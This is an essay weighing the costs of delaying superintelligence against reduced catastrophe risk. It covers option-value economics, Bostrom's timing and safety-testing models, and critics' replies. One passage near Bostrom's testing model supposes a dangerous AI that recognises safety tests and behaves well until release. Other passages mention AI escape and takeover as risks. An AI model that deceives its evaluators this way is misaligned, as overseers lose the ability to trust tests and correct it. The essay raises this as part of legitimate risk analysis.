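All these calculations treat a year's delay as the loss of a year of the best that humanity will achieve. Ord explains in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that this is right only if humanity's end has a fixed date. If all kinds of progress, from medicine to morals, came a year earlier and humanity still ended when the sun burned out, people would lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which may be far higher. But if humanity were going to destroy itself soon after discovering some terrible technology, that discovery would also come a year earlier, and people would lose a year at today's quality and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album whose songs keep improving, where the listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

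If the end moves with progress, a year's delay loses nothing in the long run and even adds another year like the present one. Advocates of caution shouldn't rely on this too heavily, though. Ord says he isn't arguing that progress is bad, and he gives a calculation that favours it. If the final years will be ten times as good as present ones, a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed is enough to make faster progress good on average. If they will be a billion times as good, which is possible if people spread among the stars, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. So for anyone who believes in an astronomical future, delay probably loses something of real value, and the case for caution has to be that a better chance of survival is worth more.

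A stronger argument for accelerationists is that speed itself makes survival more likely. Ord suspects that only effects of this kind, such as getting defensive technologies or wiser collective decisions sooner, could make advancing progress more valuable over the long term than reducing existential risk. If a ten-year pause let a reckless developer overtake a careful one and so lowered humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, Bostrom's reasoning about astronomical stakes would count against the pause. The two sides would then be arguing about which pace is safer, and pointing to the size of the future would help neither.

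### The assumptions behind the reply

An advocate of caution who argues in this way can't fairly be accused of ignoring the benefits. The argument counts them at their full astronomical size, with trillions of lives lost for every second of delay, and multiplies value by probability for benefits and catastrophes alike. Delay and extinction come out so differently only because one removes a small fraction of the future and the other removes all of it. That clears the argument of a double standard, but its conclusion still depends on several assumptions:

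- Possible future people count, and roughly as much as people now alive. On the person-affecting view the best delay is usually far shorter, often a few years at most in Bostrom's 2026 models.
- The future will probably be long, and its value adds up over time. Some moral theories reject the second part, including the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives.
- The delay makes survival more likely overall, after subtracting any dangers that grow or continue during the wait. If developers learn nothing about safety in those years, *q* equals *p* and the break-even delay is zero.
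- The delay ends. A permanent ban could forfeit the benefits altogether.
- A catastrophe caused by AI would leave almost nothing of value, even if the AIs survived and built a civilisation of their own.
- Expected value is a sound guide when the stakes are vast and the changes in probability are tiny.

Anyone who accepts the first of these has to consider how large a loss they are calling "little." On Bostrom's lower estimate, a ten-year delay would lose more than 10²¹ potential lives, and up to 620 million people now alive who could have been saved might die. These losses are small only as a share of everything that could follow, and that comparison doesn't help the people who would die.

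The last assumption becomes harder to accept as the future gets longer. In a billion-year future, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by one in a hundred million, which is too small an effect to detect. A government that kept postponing superintelligence on such grounds would be in much the same position as the passer-by who pays the mugger. In a thousand-year future, the delay would have to raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point, which is still hard to estimate, but people can at least use evidence to argue about a difference of that size.

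## The reply from irreversibility and the value of waiting

The break-even calculations above assume that humanity decides only once, to wait a set number of years and then launch superintelligence regardless of what it learns in the meantime. A real government could review the evidence after the wait and decide again, and two papers published in 1974 explain why that second decision has value. They give advocates of caution a reply that doesn't depend on future generations or on settling other galaxies.

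### A forest and a ring road

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners could not know how much Parisians would later value the forests, and nobody could restore them once the road was built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same kind of choice about natural land. Both papers found that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

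One of the economists behind the result later set it out in a short proof. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a planner who has a tract of land and two periods in which to act:

1. In the first period the planner either develops the land or leaves it alone.
2. Development is permanent, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.
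3. At the start of the second period the planner learns how much development and preservation are really worth.
4. A planner who left the land alone can now pick whichever is better. One who developed it has nothing left to decide.

Let *D* be the second-period benefit of developing the land and *P* the benefit of preserving it, and let E stand for the average over everything the planner might learn. A planner who waits and learns can expect E[max(*D*, *P*)], the average of the better option. A one-shot calculation gives only max(E[*D*], E[*P*]), the better of the two averages. The difference is the quasi-option value:

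quasi-option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

This value is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it and do what the averages suggested. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself among them, used the one-shot calculation anyway. He also shows that it is the same quantity economists use for business investment, where a firm that has not yet built a factory holds something like an option on a share. The firm has the right to buy later at a known price, and that right is valuable because the firm can decline.

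### Building now or building later

The following example applies this to AI, using invented numbers. Building superintelligence now brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 500 with probability 0.1. Waiting one period reduces the gain to 90, because some benefits come too late. If developers find out during the wait that the system is dangerous, they don't build it and get 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
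|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait and learn for certain whether the system is dangerous | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait and run a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems | 0.9 × 90 − 0.02 × 500 | 71 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |

With full learning, the quasi-option value is 81 − 31, or 50. Building later with no new knowledge has an expected payoff 9 lower than building now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the expected loss from deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Here the information is worth 50 and the loss is 9, so waiting is better.

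Here a unit of loss counts as much as a unit of gain, the probabilities are the same in every row, and building now looks good, with an expected value of 40. Waiting does better only because it keeps the option to build later, whereas a planner can't undo a dangerous system after building it. An advocate of caution who argues this way gives the catastrophe no special weight and so doesn't apply a double standard.

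The result also holds if waiting reduces the gain by much more. If waiting took 50 off the gain instead of 10, full learning would still yield 0.9 × 50, or 45. Waiting with full learning is worse than building now only if the wait destroys more than about 55 percent of the benefit. With the 80 percent test, the limit is about 44 percent.

### What has to happen during the wait

Accelerationists should point to the last row of the table, where a wait in which nobody learns anything is worth 31, less than building at once. The OECD likewise lists the opportunity to learn as a requirement for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Someone who proposes a pause therefore has to say what people will learn by the end of it.

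They don't need to know very much. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 31 + 50*s*, which exceeds 40 when *s* is above 18 percent. The test in the table never raises a false alarm, but a real one would. Suppose it catches 80 percent of dangerous systems but also flags some safe ones, which then never run. Waiting still beats building now as long as the test flags fewer than about 38 percent of the safe systems.

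Waiting can also help when no test can show whether a particular system is dangerous. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, says that delay can only be better if people expect to have better information when they decide later or expect the action itself to improve. Safety research might improve the action. If research during the delay cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5, building afterwards would be worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 500, or 60.5. Cutting it to about 8.5 percent would be enough for waiting to match the value of building now.

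Officials must also be willing to act on what they learn. If political pressure would make them launch even after a failed test, the test adds nothing and waiting is worth 31 again. If they would refuse to launch even after a perfect test, waiting is worth 0. An accelerationist who suspects that officials would refuse has a fair reason to prefer building now, even if they accept everything that Henry, Arrow and Fisher proved.

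That suspicion is about whether the wait can be undone. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a policy that people may be unable to scale back should start smaller than it otherwise would, and one that they may be unable to scale up should start larger. If both problems are possible, the best starting size could be smaller or larger. AI could be such a case, since nobody could recall a superintelligence that had taken over, and a pause might never end. In the example, waiting for full learning is no longer worthwhile if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is more than about 51 percent. With the 80 percent test, the threshold is about 44 percent.

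A pause is permanent for the people who die during it. The example counts their loss in the 10 that waiting takes off the gain. That arithmetic is legitimate, but a pause keeps options open for a society as a whole and not for everyone in it, such as a patient with a year to live.

The 1974 argument also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, but a government can allow AI to develop at many speeds. Economists have disagreed about how far the result extends to choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than most had recognised. But the result fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. So the value of waiting is a strong reason for some caution about irreversible steps, but no theorem determines how much slower AI development should be.

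### Learning by deploying

The main objection is the accelerationists' point that people make a technology safe by using it, as with aeroplanes and anaesthesia, and not by waiting. Barnett argues that many faults appear only in large-scale use, and that AI is becoming safer in the same way, so a halt would mostly interrupt the learning. In terms of the example, he says that the wait would be worth about 31 and that the information comes from deployment.

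He is right about many technologies, and the example shows why. Suppose a dangerous system does damage of only 20 before its operators notice and switch it off. Building now is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20, or 88, which is more than waiting is worth even if the wait reveals everything. This holds as long as the early damage is below 90. An air crash can kill everyone on board, but investigators can still study the wreckage and engineers can modify thousands of other aeroplanes.

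An AI takeover would leave nobody able to fix the next version. People can learn about a danger from deployment only if they survive the first serious failure and can still change the system. Barnett's examples therefore support releasing AI whose worst faults are recoverable, but they provide little evidence about a system that could disempower everyone the first time it failed. An accelerationist can answer that weaker systems give warning of what stronger ones will do. That may be true, but the history of anaesthesia cannot confirm it because it is an assumption about AI.

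Gradual adoption is an option between a full release and a halt. Suppose that people can learn about the danger only through use, and that developers release the system to a tenth of its users for the first period. If it is safe, they get 1 of the 10 that a complete wait would have lost, and then the remaining 90, for a total of 91. If it is dangerous, it does a tenth of the damage before they withdraw it. The expected value is 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50, or 76.9, compared with 40 for building everywhere at once and 31 for waiting without learning.

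This calculation holds only if harm is proportional to use, as it roughly would be with bad medical advice or faulty code. If one user or laboratory with a single copy of a dangerous system could cause the whole catastrophe, limiting the number of users would not reduce the harm, and the small release would be worth only 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 500, or 31.9.

According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025) model a society that adopts a technology while still learning what harm it does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works even if a regulator doesn't know how evidence of danger will arrive. They show that an adaptive speed limit, which changes as people learn, gives the best guarantee in the worst case. This result favours neither a fixed pause nor unrestricted adoption.

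### Why a late pause buys more than an early one

Developers can also learn about a system without delaying its development, by building it and studying it before deployment. This is central to Bostrom's multiphase model. Before superintelligence is ready to deploy, safety researchers can work only on weaker systems and on theory, because they don't know which design will matter. Once it is ready, they can run the system itself under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

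His eight scenarios all have the same windfall. In the first 0.3 years after the capability exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, and in the following year by 25 percent. After that it falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and then by 2 percent a year indefinitely. Waiting through the first two stages, a total of 1.3 years, therefore multiplies the risk by

(1 − 0.70)^0.3 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.52.

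If the risk was 50 percent when the capability arrived, it is now about 26 percent. If people had instead delayed the capability's arrival by the same 1.3 years, when the risk was falling by 5 percent a year, the risk would have dropped only from 50 percent to about 47. An early pause would have to last more than twelve years to reduce the risk as much as the late one does in 1.3 years.

The best length of pause in the model depends on how risky a launch would be today and how far off the capability is. These are the results for the scenarios in which safety improves by 5 percent a year beforehand and again in the third stage of the pause:

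| Capability arrives | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

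The same few numbers recur because one stage ends and safety progress slows at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. People in the model wait while safety is improving quickly, then launch. Amodei's "extra year or two" is in the same range, while the AI Futures Project's ten years is longer than any pause in the table. But Bostrom counts only people now alive, and anyone who also counts future generations would have reason to wait longer.

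He then lets the people in the model choose how fast to reach the capability, and in many cases they hurry. If it would normally take five years and the risk today is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to reach the capability at once and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have existed. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists and advocates of caution each get half of what they want, but the plan will satisfy neither group if they doubt that development can be paused once the capability exists.

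The length of the best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. If the capability is available now and the risk is 20 percent, doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Bostrom thinks a sudden change at that point would more likely be for the worse, for instance because specialised AI had made bioweapons easier to produce. A medical breakthrough would lengthen the pause, because people who could expect to live for centuries anyway would have less reason to take the risk. If the death rate fell to that of healthy twenty-year-olds and the risk was 50 percent, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

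The windfall is a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured these rates. In the model, the AI catastrophe also happens at launch, so an undeployed system can stay in a laboratory for a year without taking over. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI system from the danger of operating a capable one, and notes that the second continues during a pause. If researchers can't study superintelligence without some chance that it escapes, the late pause is less attractive, and hurrying to reach it is harder to justify.

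A late pause also comes when the temptation to launch is greatest. A developer that is ahead of its rivals could use its lead for safety work. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he puts current leads at a few months. A lead that short might cover the first 3.6 months of the windfall, but pausing through the following year would probably require an agreement. He suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. He says pausing too early could make such a suspension harder, since people may conclude that the first pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help.

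### A rule instead of a launch date

All these pauses have a length set in advance. Bostrom's safety-testing model removes that restriction and so comes closest to the 1974 argument. When the capability first exists, the system's risk of catastrophe is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk as before, and researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk.

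These tests are weak but informative. The average risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work has lowered it to 40 percent by the first test. A pass makes the less dangerous possibilities more likely, and the estimate drops to about 24 percent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A failure raises it to about 64 percent. At the windfall's rates, the first test comes after about two months and the second after seven. If safety then improves by 5 percent a year, the third comes after about twenty months and the fourth only after six years, so most of the early information arrives while the risk is falling fastest.

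After each test result, the people in the model compare launching now with waiting for more evidence, so the best length of wait depends on what the tests find. If the capability exists today and later progress is 5 percent a year, they wait an average of 1.4 years when the system's true initial risk is 1 percent, and 8.9 years when it is 99 percent. Without tests, they would have to choose one pause for every case. The best single pause is 3.9 years, which is needlessly long for the safe system and much too short for the dangerous one.

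Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay. In that scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If later progress is 10 percent a year instead, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to an average of 4.23, but raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In both cases testing improves welfare, as the model measures it, by about 3 to 4 percent. Bostrom says these gains are small partly because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive, and adds that real tests might also show researchers what to work on next.

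An accelerationist could accept such a rule more easily than a ten-year pause because good results would bring the launch forward, and an advocate of caution could accept it because bad results would delay the launch. They would still have to agree on the tests. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one, but that would no longer hold if the dangerous system recognised the tests and behaved well until its release. Officials would then become more confident with every pass, without any reason to. If dangerous systems always passed, the wait in the two-period example would be worth 31 again, but officials would believe it was worth 81.

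## The view that counts only people now alive

Bostrom's recommended pauses are short because he counts only people who are alive today. On this person-affecting view, benefits to later generations can't make up for a delay, and a patient who dies a year before a cure arrives gets nothing from it. His 2026 paper is the most developed argument that advocates of caution give AI's benefits too little weight. It also avoids the objection about forecasts over billions of years, because the benefit he counts is longer life for people who already exist.

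### An operation on a dying patient

Bostrom prefers the analogy of risky surgery to that of Russian roulette. His example is a bypass operation on someone with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

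The disease stands for ordinary mortality, which will kill almost everyone now alive within a few decades. The comparison works for each person but not for humanity, which has outlived every earlier generation. If the disease goes untreated, everyone alive today dies but their descendants live on, whereas a failed operation leaves nobody. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can ignore that difference, and most objections to the paper come from people who think it matters.

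### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it:

1. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so people now alive have roughly 40 years left on average.
2. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. If superintelligence gave everyone that rate permanently, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.
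3. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Expected remaining life after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. Launching lengthens life on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison leaves out the option of launching later. If a launch in ten years would be far safer, launching today at a 97 percent risk would be a terrible choice, even for someone who accepts all four steps.

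The bound, meaning the highest acceptable risk, also falls quickly if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the bound would be 33 percent. If it added no years but made life twice as good, the bound would be 50 percent. One reader of the paper questioned whether everyone would get the longer life, since rich people or rich countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If one survivor in ten lived 1,400 years and the others still lived 40, the average would be 176 years and the bound 77 percent. If only one in a hundred did, the bound would be about 25 percent. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would get the benefits out of the paper.

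He also treats death as the worst outcome. Another reader objected that an AI serving only a few powerful people might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, which some would think worse than death. Including such outcomes would lower the bound. Bostrom points out, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

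### When to launch

A patient can postpone an operation while surgeons improve, and people can postpone superintelligence while safety research does. Bostrom's basic timing model uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the rate at which people die before superintelligence, 1/40 or 0.025 a year.
- *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007 a year.
- *p*₀ is today's transition risk, the one-off chance of catastrophe from creating or deploying much more capable AI.
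- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a share *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10 percent a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.

After *t* years, a share *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) of today's people are still alive, and the transition risk is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). Average remaining life, *E*(*t*), is the time people live before the launch plus the 1/*m*₁ years that those still alive gain if it succeeds:

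*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁.

Setting the slope of this curve to zero and solving for *t* gives the best time to launch, *t*\*:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Under the formula, another year of waiting is worthwhile if safety work improves the chance of a successful launch by more than ordinary mortality reduces people's chance of living to see it. The two effects are equal when the transition risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the starting risk. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, that level is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19 percent. People who start with a risk of 50 percent should therefore wait about 9.4 years for it to fall that far. People who start at 10 percent are already below that level and should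 launch at once.

In the 50 percent case, waiting raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. People who ran the model again a year later would get a shorter wait, because the risk would by then be closer to the level at which they should launch. One reader had feared that they would get the same wait each time and so never launch.

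These are the best waits in the model for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Risk falls each year by | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% | Risk today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
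| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

In the model, a long wait is best only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 80 percent, and never launching is best only if the risk is above 97 percent.

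### How many people die in a year of waiting

Barnett judges that a one-year delay would be worth accepting if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be worth accepting for a cut of one point. We can also check these judgements by counting deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year.

| Delay | Fall in extinction risk | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion | Most lives the delay could lose |
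|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 percentage points | 800 million | 62 million |
| 10 years | 1 percentage point | 80 million | 620 million |

Given his premises, Barnett is right about both cases by a wide margin. A pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay, so a ten-year pause would have to lower it by nearly 8 points. If superintelligence would have prevented only half of the deaths in those ten years, about 4 points would be enough. Many advocates of caution think a well-used decade would lower the risk by more than that, so they could defend the pause without mentioning future generations.

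Nearly a billion deaths would be too high an estimate for a ten-year delay. At today's rate, a billion deaths would take about sixteen years, though the annual number will rise as the world's population ages.

Bostrom's timing model greatly overstates how many people now alive would die in the first few years, which matter most for a short delay. At its death rate of 0.025 a year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die annually, more than three times the real number. Bostrom derived this rate from the average of 40 years that people have left and assumed it stays constant. But most people now alive are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away.

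If the model uses the present death rate of about 0.8 percent a year and safety improves by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 6 percent, not 19. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20. From 10 percent, people should wait about four and a half years instead of launching at once. The 20 years is somewhat too long, because today's people will die at a higher rate as they get older. But the correction still favours caution, and it probably also applies to the staged pauses and safety tests described earlier, since those models start from the same uncorrected death rate.

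Bostrom meant his numbers as illustrations and advises readers not to fixate on them. His general point still holds after the correction, since the best wait remains years rather than centuries. But "launch at once" becomes much harder to justify at risks of 10 or 20 percent, the range many people estimate.

### Impatience, better lives and priority for the worse off

Discounting future years weakens the case for hurrying here, although it weakened the case for waiting in the astronomical waste argument, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that each person might gain. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the bound from 97 percent to about 44 percent. In Bostrom's timing model, discounting lengthens the recommended wait at a 50 percent risk from 9.4 years to 11.3 if safety improves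 by 10 percent a year. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. But even an unlimited improvement wouldn't justify an immediate launch at this level of risk. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety improving by 10 percent a year, waiting is better even then if the risk is above about 34 percent, because raising the chance of reaching that life matters more than reaching it a year sooner. Most waits become slightly longer if each extra year of life counts for less than the one before.

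These averages treat everyone alike, but some people can wait more easily than others. Bostrom says that old, ill, poor or miserable people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and that the old and ill may not live to see better odds. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, should therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who weighs everybody's interests equally. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait more easily, but Bostrom replies that people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

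It is harder to decide whether age itself makes someone badly off. One could say that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He also considers the view that about seventy years make a full life and that people gain little by living longer. That view would favour a much later launch, because the old would have hardly anything to gain from an earlier one, while the young would have the most to lose.

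He argues that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, though it can't show how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

The argument from priority is reasonable, but Bostrom doesn't calculate how far it would bring the launch forward. The argument also depends on poor and ill people getting the treatments. If the cures reached rich countries decades before poor ones, an early launch would expose the worst-off people to the same danger as everyone else but benefit them much less.

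### Whether the paper recommends a gamble

Some readers took the 97 percent bound as advice. Bostrom says in a note that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader worked out that, by the same arithmetic, people should accept a machine certain to kill 97 percent of them as long as the other 3 percent lived 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to a 97 percent chance that everybody dies, because the survivors could have children.

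Bostrom answered that he meant the bound to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the reader's lottery would leave its winners and losers extremely unequal. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't justify quoting the 97 percent figure as a reason to proceed.

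The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the disclaimers make matters worse. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which Bostrom advances the bold claim that people should hurry and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that hurrying follows from the person-affecting view. Häggström says that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and that Bostrom has put off, perhaps forever, the analysis that counts future generations. He is alarmed that politicians or AI executives might act on the paper.

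Jan Kulveit had made a similar prediction in the online discussion, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible, saying that he has no particular talent for staying on message. Bostrom states the paper's limits in its subtitle and several times in the text. But in the conclusion he also says, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a hurried reader could easily miss those limits.

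Bostrom told Kulveit that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several theories share influence. He had already acknowledged in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that speed matters much more to someone who counts only existing people. In the 2026 paper he works that view out in detail, without withdrawing what he wrote about the view that also counts future people.

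Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Kulveit had complained that in this version of the surgery a social planner decides and the patient's wishes don't count. Bostrom replied that a patient deciding about an operation may still want someone to explain the odds, and that people can study the trade-offs without settling who should choose. That is true, but it makes the analogy less useful to accelerationists, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are, and nobody has asked for humanity's.

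Häggström expects that an average person would refuse to take even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but he offers no survey to support the guess.

### Children and the survival of humanity

People alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Kulveit mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one can understand. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes. He says that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, since most already live among devices and institutions they can't explain. But he admits that the wish for the world not to end requires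 the separate analysis he set aside.

Oliver Habryka considered this omission fatal. He thought a paper about existing people should include what they want, and they want humanity to continue. Governments plan for the climate decades ahead and for nuclear waste centuries ahead. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and often leave debts to later generations. He thought their behaviour was closer to serving current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

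Both can be right. People may care much less about a stranger in the year 3000 than about their own parents and still think extinction a terrible loss. The evidence about how strongly they feel is mixed. A commenter who sided with Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

Another reader added concern for future generations to Bostrom's model and showed that even a mild concern would change the timing a great deal. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best launch date is eight months away, and people can expect to live another 1,120 years on average. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.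 The longer wait shortens their expected lives so little because dates near the best one are almost as good for the people now alive.

An accelerationist can object that the living would not share this sacrifice equally. People who died during the 11 years would miss the launch entirely, while the others would get a safer one. But someone who makes this objection is appealing to fairness towards particular people, so they can no longer rely on average life expectancy alone. They would also have to consider fairness to a healthy child whom a failed launch would kill.

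### Other ways to live longer

On this view, launching superintelligence is worth a large risk only if nothing else will save the people now alive. Several readers complained that Bostrom examines many possible rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He does calculate what would follow if it did. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

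Even a smaller improvement, such as halving the death rate, lengthens the best wait in his basic model from 9.4 years to about 15, assuming a risk of 50 percent and safety that improves by 10 percent a year. His results therefore depend on how much ordinary medicine will improve, which he never forecasts. The people who expect the most from narrow medical AI have the most reason to accept a delay.

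Other readers suggested cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during a pause might still be revived later, whereas an AI catastrophe might destroy the frozen along with everyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. He has more hope that AI short of superintelligence will speed up longevity medicine, and he counts this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

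## How probable the catastrophe and the benefits are

In his models, Bostrom lets readers choose the starting risk, and that choice largely determines whether it is best to launch at once or wait for years. He doesn't estimate how likely the cures are either. Researchers have asked experts about both the risk and the cures, but in more detail about extinction.

### Estimates of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from October 2023. The survey went to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 percent among those asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, and also 5 percent among those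 asked for the chance that they would do so within 100 years. It was 10 percent among those asked for the chance that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

The 10 percent is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes it. Respondents were assigned their question at random, so the difference probably came from the wording. People may find an outcome easier to believe when the question names a cause.

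The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It collected forecasts from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

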